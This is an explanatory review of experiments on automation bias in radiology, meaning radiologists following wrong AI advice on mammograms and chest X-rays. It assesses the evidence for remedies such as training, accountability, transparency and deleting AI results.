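# Automation Bias in Radiology: Which Remedies Have Been Tested, and What Trials Are Still Needed

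## Automation bias in radiology and the remedies proposed for it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgement or contradictory evidence. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in studies of pilots and cockpit automation. In radiology, the automated system is usually artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses an X-ray, mammogram or scan and marks or scores possible disease. The radiologist examines the same image, sees the output and decides what to report. If the radiologist accepts an incorrect output, a healthy patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, or a patient with cancer may receive a normal report.

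Radiologists have proposed several remedies: training, holding readers accountable for their results, making the software more transparent, and using AI to sort examinations rather than to advise on each one. Each proposal assumes that wrong AI advice makes radiologists err more often and that the remedy reduces those extra errors. Two mammography experiments, published in 2023 and 2026, address the first assumption. Testing the second requires a separate experiment for each remedy.

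### How radiologists read with AI

In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms of women without symptoms and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination, but many countries struggle to staff this. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, describes a different arrangement in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in screening. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. Readers looked at the images first without the marks and then with them.

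Other systems show their marks from the start, or suggest a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Category 1 means a normal mammogram, 2 a benign finding, and 3 a probably benign finding that usually calls for a follow-up examination. Categories 4 and 5 indicate increasing suspicion of cancer and usually lead to a biopsy. Software that shows marks typically computes a continuous score and displays a mark when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but puts more marks on healthy tissue. The radiologist gets advice on every image, whether or not it is marked, because a reader who knows that the software has analysed a mammogram can take the absence of a mark as reassurance.

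Wrong advice can therefore lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as recalling a healthy woman because the AI flagged her mammogram. An omission error is missing a finding because the AI did not flag it. Conti and colleagues describe an omission error in which the AI shows no abnormality on a mammogram during a busy session, and the radiologist signs it off as negative without a close look and misses a small mass with spiky edges.

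Radiologists can also err by ignoring the AI when it is right. Conti and colleagues discuss this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A remedy that taught radiologists to disregard the software would eliminate both automation bias and the software's benefit, so any test of a remedy has to measure both.

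### The basic measure

Radiologists make mistakes without any AI. Conti and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% to 6% of the readings of practising radiologists contain a diagnostic error. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed may simply have found it hard to see, and so the error alone is no evidence of automation bias. To isolate what the AI contributed, researchers need unaided reading, in which radiologists read the same images without any AI output. The basic measure is then a subtraction:

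automation bias = error rate with wrong advice − error rate in unaided reading of the same cases

Suppose an AI fails to mark 20 cancers. Radiologists reading without the AI miss 6 of them, or 30%. When they know the AI has checked the images and marked nothing, they miss 11, or 55%. Automation bias accounts for the 5 additional misses, a difference of 25 percentage points, and the other 6 would have happened anyway.

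The comparison should use the same cases because an image that misleads software may well be difficult for people too. Comparing images that the AI got wrong with images that it got right will therefore tend to exaggerate the bias. It also helps to calculate the difference separately for cancers that the AI missed and for healthy patients whom it flagged, since the two results can differ greatly and may even have opposite signs.

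### The 2023 experiment with planted errors

Computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks images, had already raised concern that automated marks could impair radiologists' reading. In May 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported an experiment that tested this concern for AI. 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, with a category suggested on screen by what they believed was an AI system. There was no real AI system, so the researchers could decide which suggestions would be wrong. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, a training set that gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

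The readers formed three groups by experience. The most senior group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal *Radiology*. The release also gives the size of each group.

| Group | Readers | Correct category, right advice | Correct category, wrong advice | Difference |
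|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed almost identically when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the average inexperienced reader rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the average very experienced reader between five and six. The drop in accuracy with wrong advice was statistically significant in every group.

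It is tempting to read the last column as the size of the automation bias. It isn't, because the experiment had no unaided control: every radiologist read every mammogram with a suggestion on the screen. The column compares accuracy on one set of images with accuracy on another, and three things can contribute to the gap. Write A for accuracy with advice and U for accuracy unaided, and mark with R the images that came with right advice and with W those that came with wrong advice. Then

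A(R) − A(W) = [A(R) − U(R)] + [U(R) − U(W)] + [U(W) − A(W)]

The first bracket is the help that readers got from right advice. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Only the third, the loss from wrong advice, is automation bias. All three contain an unaided accuracy that nobody measured. Suppose the inexperienced readers, working alone, would have rated 65% of the first set and 50% of the second correctly. The gap of 59.9 points would then consist of 14.7 points of help, 15 points of difficulty and 30.2 points of automation bias, about half of the total, though other assumed accuracies would change this split.

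Still, the third bracket is probably not zero. For the inexperienced group, it would be zero only if those readers, unaided, rated no more than 19.8% of the 12 mammograms correctly, and choosing at random among five categories would get 20% right. A comparison between the groups supports the same conclusion. Dratsch and colleagues calculated a "degree of bias" score for how far the wrong suggestions pulled readers' ratings. When the suggested category was too high, the score averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. All three groups saw the same images, so difficulty alone cannot explain the differences, although inexperienced readers may also overrate harmless findings when they read alone. The experiment provides good evidence that wrong advice changed radiologists' ratings, but poor evidence of how much.

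Two features of the study design limit what the results imply for patients. First, the outcome was an exact match with the correct BI-RADS category, and a wrong category may not change a patient's care. A reader who moves from 4 to 5, for example, still sends the woman for a biopsy. Second, the AI was wrong in 30% of the test images, and the researchers chose its errors. Radiologists who use a real product see the errors it actually makes, at a rate they may not have noticed, and could trust it more or less than the study's readers trusted the AI.

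### The 2026 eye-tracking study

A smaller study from the University of Nottingham included the missing control. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) summarised it in a conference abstract, *Automation bias in action*, and the full paper appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI system from Lunit, which marked any region whose suspicion score reached 10 out of 100.

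The researchers included real errors by the software in the test set: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy examinations it had wrongly flagged. The set also contained 26 cancers the software had correctly flagged and 6 healthy examinations it had correctly left unflagged. Pathology or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader caught) fell from 71% unaided in the first round to 39% with AI in the second, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Because the same people read the same images both times, automation bias can be measured directly as the rise in the median miss rate. That rate rose from 29% to 61%, an automation bias of 32 percentage points, all of it in omission errors.

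The 14 false alarms gave the opposite result. Median specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader did not recall, rose from 21% when readers worked alone to 39% when the screen showed a wrong mark. Wrong recalls therefore fell from 79% to 61%, so the basic measure is minus 18 points. Readers made fewer commission errors with the wrong marks, whereas automation bias should have produced more.

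One image in the study suggests how this might happen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI put three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The analysis counts a score of 35% as a false alarm, but a radiologist who was already worried about the image might reasonably find it reassuring. If so, some of the advice that the study classed as incorrect was partly accurate.

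The order of the rounds could also explain the result, because all ten readers did the unaided round first and the AI round second. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, for whatever reason, they would have caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the study found. This explanation can be checked against the 26 cancers that the AI flagged correctly, since a general reluctance would lower sensitivity there too. The eye-tracking data count somewhat against this explanation. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' gaze changed only on images where the AI was wrong.

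A fixation is a moment in which the eye rests on one spot. For cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. For false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the false alarms. Taib and colleagues take the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less where the AI had not highlighted the lesion, and so failed to find it.

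That is plausible, but the change in gaze is very small compared with the change in sensitivity. A drop of 0.03 fixations per second is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. An average rate over the whole image also does not distinguish a radiologist who never looked at the tumour from one who looked at it but dismissed it because the AI had left it unmarked. This distinction matters for remedies because a rule that makes radiologists search the whole image would help the first more than the second.

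In an earlier, somewhat larger eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women (RSNA, 2025). They detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and they spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues describe this change as a more efficient search. The same habit would make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer in an area the AI left unmarked, so the improved accuracy and the automation bias may have a common source.

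The two automation-bias experiments had conflicting results on commission errors. Inexperienced readers in the 2023 study followed suggestions that were too high, whereas readers in the 2026 study recalled fewer healthy women when the AI raised a false alarm. Experience may explain part of the difference, since the very experienced readers in 2023 followed such suggestions least. The advice also took different forms. In 2023 the AI suggested a BI-RADS category, which is the decision the radiologist has to make, while in 2026 it showed a mark with a low score and left that decision open.

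Taib and colleagues ask software makers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. The obvious way to do this is to lower the software's threshold for marking an image, but images with more marks take longer to read. AuntMinnie reports a median of 25 seconds for images without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, and the researchers warn against adding marks for that reason.

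Their figures come from a pilot study. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 images, a far higher rate than any clinic would tolerate, and two thirds of the women had cancer. The researchers list as limitations the small number of healthy examinations that the AI correctly left unmarked, the use of a single vendor's software, and the readers' limited experience of working with AI. Sánchez (2026) appraised both experiments in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for the size of the effect. For omission errors, though, the 2026 experiment has the comparison that the 2023 experiment lacked, and a change of mood between rounds seems unlikely to explain a fall from ten cancers detected to five or six.

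### The remedies proposed in 2023

In an editorial published with the 2023 experiment, the radiologist Pascal Baltzer proposed four strategies against automation bias. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) lists them as continuing training, accountability, transparent and validated algorithms, and the use of AI for triage in the background. The editorial did not test these strategies, and the nearest evidence for them came from the accompanying study. All 27 radiologists in the experiment worked under the same conditions, so it could show automation bias but could not compare radiologists with and without a remedy.

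Continuing training is meant to teach radiologists what the software can do and where it fails, so that they know when to doubt it. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that Baltzer connected training with knowledge of the AI's reliability. The best support for training in the 2023 data is indirect, in that the five very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than their less experienced colleagues. But years of reading mammograms differ from a course on AI, and even these five assigned the wrong category to more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice.

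Baltzer proposed using benchmarking and feedback to make radiologists more accountable. A department would compare each radiologist's decisions with a standard or with colleagues' results, then tell the radiologist how they had done. The reasoning is that people check a decision more carefully when they expect to answer for it. Dratsch similarly suggested in the RSNA press release that users who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. His experiment did not vary how accountable the readers felt, so it did not test this idea.

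The proposal for transparent and validated algorithms combines two remedies. Validation means testing the software on patients other than those it learned from, which should lower the number of wrong suggestions without changing how radiologists respond to the ones that remain. Transparency means showing the radiologist some of the grounds for a suggestion or how certain it is. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reaches its results. His own experiment is mildly discouraging about transparency. It displayed the AI's result as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the mammogram that the reader could switch off, and accuracy was still very low on images where the AI's advice was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group without the heatmap, so we can't tell whether the overlay helped a little, did nothing or made the wrong suggestions more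 convincing.

In background triage, the AI sorts examinations, for instance into those for one reader and those for two, and the radiologist then reads them without a suggested diagnosis to follow. This avoids commission errors of the kind induced in the 2023 study. Omission errors may remain, because a radiologist who knows that the AI has classed an examination as low-risk is already somewhat reassured before opening it. The 2023 study had no triage arm, so it provides no estimate of the effect.

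### The same advice three years later

In March 2026 Conti and colleagues published recommendations that overlap heavily with Baltzer's. They call for education about AI and its risks, including lessons on cognitive bias, simulation exercises and discussion of past mistakes, for example through a scheme in which senior residents present selected reading errors to junior ones. They also recommend explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a model reached its output, arguing that a radiologist could check the suggestion against the image. They do not list accountability separately, as Baltzer does, but they keep feedback from colleagues as part of a call for better communication.

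They also recommend that radiologists read the image independently before looking at the AI's result. But they write that this order raises sensitivity while possibly lowering specificity and taking longer, whereas showing the AI's marks from the start improves both sensitivity and specificity and saves time. The order they recommend to protect against bias may therefore do worse on average than the one that makes that bias more likely. To choose between them, a hospital would need to know how many errors the independent first reading prevents when the AI is wrong, which Conti and colleagues don't report.

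The rest of their list has the same gap, because they describe no experiment in which radiologists received wrong AI advice with and without one of the recommended measures. The scheme with the residents concerns interpretation errors in general, and the case for explainable AI rests on what a radiologist could do with an explanation. They do call for systematic studies of how to fit AI into image reading, and for structured guidelines to reduce automation bias.

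The editorials that accompanied the eye-tracking study in July 2026 show that the advice had changed little. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for greater awareness of automation bias among radiologists and particular care in training residents. But according to Hall, she thought the most reliable solution would probably be for each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of images representative of its own patients, because an update to the AI or the mammography machine can change performance without the radiologists noticing. Such tests could reveal that an AI has started to miss more cancers, but not how many of those cancers the radiologists using it would catch.

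## Saving or deleting the AI result: a chest X-ray experiment

A month after the 2023 mammography experiment appeared, a team at Brown University published a small pilot study of chest X-rays. Unlike the mammography experiment, it included an unaided control and compared remedies. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with it. The AI gave the same answers each time, and the researchers changed only whether the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file and whether a box on the image marked the suspicious region.

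Baltzer did not list either measure. Both involve how a hospital sets up its software, so they would probably be cheaper than retraining a department.

### The cover story and the four conditions

The AI programs in the experiment were not real, though the radiologists thought they were helping to evaluate several. Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist and co-author, had chosen the answer for every image. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the X-ray, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. The radiologist then said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

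Half of the patients had lung cancer. The sham AI called 4 of the 45 cancers normal and 8 of the 45 cancer-free X-rays abnormal. Its sensitivity was therefore 91% (41/45) and its specificity 82% (37/45). The experimenter told the radiologists, truthfully, that the AI scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They therefore had reason to trust it but knew that it made mistakes.

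The four sessions took place at least a month apart:

- No AI: the radiologists read the X-rays alone, supposedly as a control for the programs.
- Result kept: the experimenter said that in clinical use the AI result would stay in the patient's file.
- Result deleted: the experimenter said that the company deleted the AI result after each reading.
- Result kept, with a box: the instructions were those for a kept result, and a thin white box also marked the suspicious region whenever the AI's answer was "abnormal".

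Everyone did the session without AI first and the session with the box last. The order of the other two sessions varied from reader to reader.

The instructions, which Bernstein and colleagues print in a supplement, differed in more than whether the AI result would be kept or deleted. The experimenter said in the kept sessions, but not in the deleted session, that the researchers would also keep the radiologist's own answers. In the deleted session alone, he described the AI as being there to help. These remarks could partly explain any difference between the sessions.

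After the last session, the researchers revealed the deception and excluded one of the six radiologists from the analysis. This reader had suspected that the study was about his or her behaviour, and had not noticed that some results were kept and others deleted. The exclusion is understandable, but it removed the person least likely to respond to the remedy, and some radiologists in an ordinary hospital would not notice the storage policy either.

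### How much of the added error each remedy removed

A missed cancer here means that the radiologist recommended no CT for a patient with lung cancer, and an unneeded CT is one recommended for a patient without lung cancer. The table gives the rates of both on the 12 cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The automation bias is each rate minus the rate when radiologists worked without the AI. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

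| Condition | Missed cancers (4 images) | Automation bias | Unneeded CTs (8 images) | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | – | 51.4% | – |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 30.3 points (p = 0.006) | 86.0% | 34.6 points (p = 0.01) |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 24.0 points (p = 0.009) | 80.5% | 29.1 points (p = 0.008) |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 18.0 points (p = 0.02) | 80.5% | 29.1 points (p = 0.052) |

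When the AI result was kept and there was no box, wrong advice raised missed cancers by 30.3 points and unneeded CTs by 34.6 points. Deleting the result removed 6.3 points of the increase in missed cancers (21%, p = 0.13) and 5.5 points of the increase in unneeded CTs (16%, p = 0.03). The box removed 12.3 points of the increase in missed cancers (41%, p = 0.04) and the same 5.5 points for unneeded CTs (p = 0.19). The box therefore left 59% of the added missed cancers in place, and about 80% or more of the added errors remained in the other three comparisons.

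Bernstein and colleagues conclude that both measures reduce the effect of wrong advice. But each had a statistically significant effect on only one kind of error, deletion on unneeded CTs and the box on missed cancers. In their key points, they say the box reduced both kinds.

Neither remedy seems to have reduced the AI's benefit to readers on the 78 images where its advice was right. Readers working alone recommended a CT for 88.3% of the cancers that the AI would later flag correctly. This rose to 95.1% with the result kept, 94.7% with it deleted and 97.8% with the box. On the cancer-free images that the AI correctly called normal, readers were right 77.3% of the time alone and about 90% of the time in all three AI sessions.

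Multiplying each error rate by its number of images gives the expected errors per reader over all 90 X-rays. The total is about 17 without AI, 14 with the result kept, 13 with it deleted and 12 with the box. So the sham AI reduced errors overall, even though it sharply increased them on the 12 images where it was wrong. The overall reduction depends on how often the researchers chose to make the AI wrong, and some of it may have come from practice, since the unaided session was first.

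### A few decisions carry the result

With five readers and four images, each condition had only 20 readings of cancers the AI had missed. The published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but they correspond to roughly seven misses by the readers with the result kept, five with it deleted and four with the box. The advantage of the box is therefore a difference of two or three decisions. For unneeded CTs, each condition had 40 readings, and the 5.5-point advantage of deletion amounts to about two of them.

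This evidence is weak. Suppose three decisions improved with the box and none got worse. If the box had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. For the two decisions behind the effect of deletion, the probability is 2 × (1/2)², or 50%. The published p-values of 0.04 and 0.03 are much smaller because they come from a model that makes further assumptions about how readers and images vary. Such models can produce p-values that are too low when there are so few readers and images. The researchers also made four comparisons between a remedy and the kept result. If neither remedy worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%.

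The harm from wrong advice is much better supported than the remedies because it was large, at about six extra misses in 20 readings and 14 extra CTs in 40. Its exact size is less certain because Atalay picked the four cancers for the AI to miss from images that the group had read well in the session without AI, and the researchers used that same session as the control. Some of those good readings were presumably luck, so readers would probably have missed more than 2.7% in a second unaided session. Unaided readers missed 11.7% of the other 41 cancers. If their true unaided miss rate on the four were also 11.7%, the automation bias with a kept result would be 21.3 points instead of 30.3. Deletion would then have removed 30% of that bias and the box 58%.

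Bernstein and colleagues argue instead that the real effects are larger than those they measured. One reason they give is that, for the cases where the AI was wrong, they chose X-rays that radiologists tended to read correctly. That is true of the four cancers but hardly of the eight false alarms. Readers working alone recommended an unneeded CT 51.4% of the time for those eight, compared with 22.7% for the other cancer-free X-rays.

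All six readers worked at one institution and were co-authors of the article, although they did not know the experiment's purpose while they took part.

### Did the box help, or the practice?

The radiologists had read every X-ray three times before they saw the box. They might have remembered a faint nodule or become better at reading this set of images. Because nobody used the box earlier, there is no way to separate its effect from that of practice in these data.

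The box appeared only when the AI's answer was "abnormal", so the four cancers that it missed never had one. Yet the box seemed to help most on those images, even though the screen looked the same in the session with boxes as in the sessions without them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images save the reader some searching, which leaves more attention for images without a box. That is possible, but it's a speculative explanation for two or three decisions. Any such extra attention made almost no difference on the cancer-free X-rays that the AI correctly called normal, where accuracy went from 89.7% to 90.7%. However, a closer search might help less on those images, since they contain no cancer to find.

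The box would more naturally help with false alarms, because it shows the radiologist which patch of lung to check before dismissing the AI's answer. Each box in this experiment covered between a sixth and a quarter of a lung, and Atalay placed the misleading ones over crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows that could pass for disease. Readers still recommended a CT for 80.5% of these patients. A plain box also shows only where to look, whereas a saliency heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image most influenced the output, so experiments on heatmaps need separate treatment.

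Marking suspicious regions does not protect radiologists from omission errors. The commercial software that Taib and colleagues tested marked such regions, yet readers' median miss rate on cancers it left unmarked still rose by 32 points. The study did not include a version without marks, so it cannot show whether the marks made the rise smaller.

Bernstein and colleagues also did not include a condition that combined a deleted result with a box, so the joint effect of the two measures is unknown. If their effects added up, the miss rate would be 14.4% (33.0 − 6.3 − 12.3), still 11.7 percentage points above the unaided rate.

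### Why a record might push readers towards the AI

Bernstein and colleagues offer a legal explanation for the effect of deletion, if it is real. When the AI result is kept on file, it could be used in a lawsuit against a radiologist who wrongly overruled it, so agreeing looks safer. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) that a hundred correct disagreements would not help the radiologist in the one case that went wrong. The fear may be justified. Garris's *Fault Lines* (2025) reports mock-jury research suggesting that people blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality when the AI had detected it.

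Fear of being sued would explain unneeded CTs better than missed cancers. Overruling an "abnormal" result is legally risky because the patient may have cancer, whereas overruling a "normal" one usually leads to an extra scan, which seldom ends in court. If this fear were the main cause, deletion should reduce unneeded CTs more than missed cancers. The reductions were almost equal, at 5.5 and 6.3 points, but there were too few readings to conclude much from this. Perhaps radiologists follow a result in the patient's file because it seems more official. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so any fear was imagined. Real liability might make the effect of a record larger, but the effect might also be smaller in a clinic, where no experimenter would keep reminding radiologists that the record existed.

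The finding complicates the proposal to make radiologists more accountable. Baltzer wanted them to be accountable for getting the diagnosis right, but a record of disagreements makes them accountable for departing from the AI. The experiment also included something like Baltzer's version, because the experimenter, to encourage effort, told the radiologists that he and Atalay would compare their performance with that of their colleagues. Wrong advice still produced a large automation bias, but all the radiologists were told this, so we can't say whether expecting the comparison reduced the bias.

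### No replication, and good reasons to keep records

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between kept and deleted results. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that more research was needed on how to organise work with AI, and that related projects were under way. There is better evidence that readers do worse when the software misses a finding. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and others on computer-aided detection. Readers without the software identified 46% of cancers, while a separate group identified 21% when the software had failed to mark them. That difference of 25 percentage points is close to the 30 in the chest X-ray study and the 32 in the 2026 mammography study.

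Professional guidance does not favour deletion. A consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows* would require hospitals to send AI findings to both the image archive and the reporting system. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises each practice to decide how its policy on retaining and purging data applies to AI results. It also notes that some US states may require radiologists to report the AI output.

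The main argument for keeping results is that hospitals need them to detect when the software is failing. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, some attendees worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. The radiologist Hugh Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist. Hospitals couldn't make this comparison without a record of the AI's answers. Patients may also object to deletion. In the survey *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 90.5% of respondents wanted a full explanation whenever a radiologist's conclusion differed from the AI's.

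A hospital could try to get both benefits by storing AI results in a monitoring database outside the patient's file. It is unknown whether that would reassure radiologists, particularly if a court could order the hospital to hand over the database. For now, the case for deletion rests on about two CT recommendations out of 40, which is too little to justify giving up the records.

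## Holding radiologists accountable: simulator studies, feedback and mock juries

Fear of a lawsuit, which may have influenced the chest X-ray readers, is only one form of accountability. A hospital could also ask radiologists to justify their decisions, or show them how often they are right. These measures would work in different ways, so evidence that one works does not show that the others do.

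Requiring radiologists to justify their decisions is meant to restore their sense of responsibility. Psychologists have found that people who share a task often put in less effort because each feels less responsible for the result, and the same may happen when someone shares a task with a machine.

Feedback should give radiologists information they didn't have. For example, a radiologist who learns that she missed four of the last five cancers the AI left unmarked can start searching unmarked images more thoroughly.

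Legal liability for careless errors should discourage radiologists from accepting the software's answer without checking it, but its effect depends on what jurors consider careless. If jurors are harsher on radiologists who overruled the software than on those who followed it, liability may encourage deference instead.

### Students and pilots at a flight simulator

Much of the case for accountability comes from flight-simulation experiments that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that automation bias fell when the researchers held participants accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountable participants checked the automated aid more and made better decisions. Both standards include cases where the aid is wrong, so participants could not do well just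 by agreeing with it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes another of the group's experiments with this kind of task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events but failed to announce 6 of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, and students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The automation bias was therefore 38 percentage points, somewhat more than the 32 points for missed cancers in the 2026 mammography experiment.

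The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and the students followed it on 3.92 of them on average, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The students also underestimated how many events the aid announced, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

People in the simulator can avoid these errors by looking at the gauges, and accountability will probably make them look more often. A gauge in the red zone leaves no room for doubt. Checking is less conclusive in radiology, because a radiologist who takes a second look at a faint shadow may still be unsure what it is, and may then reasonably give some weight to the AI's opinion.

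The students' inexperience is a smaller problem. In the experiments reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), experts as well as novices failed to monitor automated systems closely when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not prevent this. It matters more that students in a laboratory have little at stake until a researcher makes them accountable. Radiologists sign their reports and already answer to patients, colleagues and courts, so one more demand for accountability may add little.

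Results from professional pilots support this concern. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case a hospital could not produce the same behaviour by imposing a rule. Pilots also resemble radiologists more than students do, since they are trained professionals who are already responsible for other people's safety.

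### Two later experiments with students

Students have not always responded to accountability either. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. That is encouraging, but it could have disappeared because students with the less reliable aid improved or because those with the more reliable aid got worse. The result also compares students using the two aids with each other, not with unaided students.

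Kupfer and colleagues found no benefit in an experiment on hiring. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants using an AI dashboard, then do the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these mistakes by opening the applicants' more detailed pages.

The researchers told one group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group felt more responsible than the control group, scoring 3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale, but chose no better. On average, they picked 4.16 of the five suitable applicants for the first job and 4.19 for the second, while the control group picked 4.10 and 4.46.

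This experiment could easily have missed a real effect because the control group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. The evidence on checking is imprecise. For the first job, the accountable group opened about two more of the most detailed pages than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about four fewer to eight more.

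Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people improve when held accountable for how they reach a decision, but not when held accountable for its outcome. This explanation fits their own result poorly, because they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. It also conflicts with the benefit Skitka's group found when participants were accountable for accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues also offer a more convincing explanation, taken from Skitka's group. People in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them, so a control group already feels somewhat accountable.

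If a radiology department made radiologists write a reason only when they overruled the AI, agreeing with it would save them work, and they might defer to it more. The department could avoid this by asking for reasons on a random sample of readings, including those where the radiologist and the AI agreed. None of these experiments compared such rules or involved medical images.

### Feedback and what audits measure

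The benchmarking that Baltzer proposed is a form of feedback. Few trials, if any, appear to have measured whether it makes radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI advice.

In ordinary practice, physicians often do not learn whether their diagnoses were correct (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026), and without timely feedback they cannot tell whether the advice they followed was right. In breast screening, a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman can learn the result of the further tests within weeks, but a missed cancer may be found only at the next screening round, or as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between a negative screening examination and the next scheduled one.

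Screening programmes audit their readers, usually by recall rate, cancers detected per thousand women and the share of recalled women who have cancer. Audits may also count interval cancers, and some programmes give readers standard test sets and compare their scores. These figures help identify radiologists who miss too many cancers or recall too many women. But a detection rate combines cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong, and automation bias appears only in the cases it got wrong.

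The effect on the total can be too small to notice. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year with AI, that 40 of the women have cancer, and that the AI leaves 5 of those cancers unmarked. If wrong advice raises her miss rate on the unmarked cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the 2026 mammography experiment, she misses an additional

5 × 0.32 = 1.6 cancers a year.

The number of cancers she detects would vary by about six from year to year through chance alone (the square root of a count in the mid-thirties). If the AI also helps her find two of the 35 cancers it does mark, her detection rate goes up and she gets a good audit result.

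Useful feedback on reliance would need the AI's output, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis for each examination. It would also have to report how often the radiologist followed the AI when it was wrong and how often she overruled it when it was right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research in which novices were more easily misled by wrong advice, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice. Telling everyone to agree with the AI less often could therefore help novices but harm the patients of experienced radiologists.

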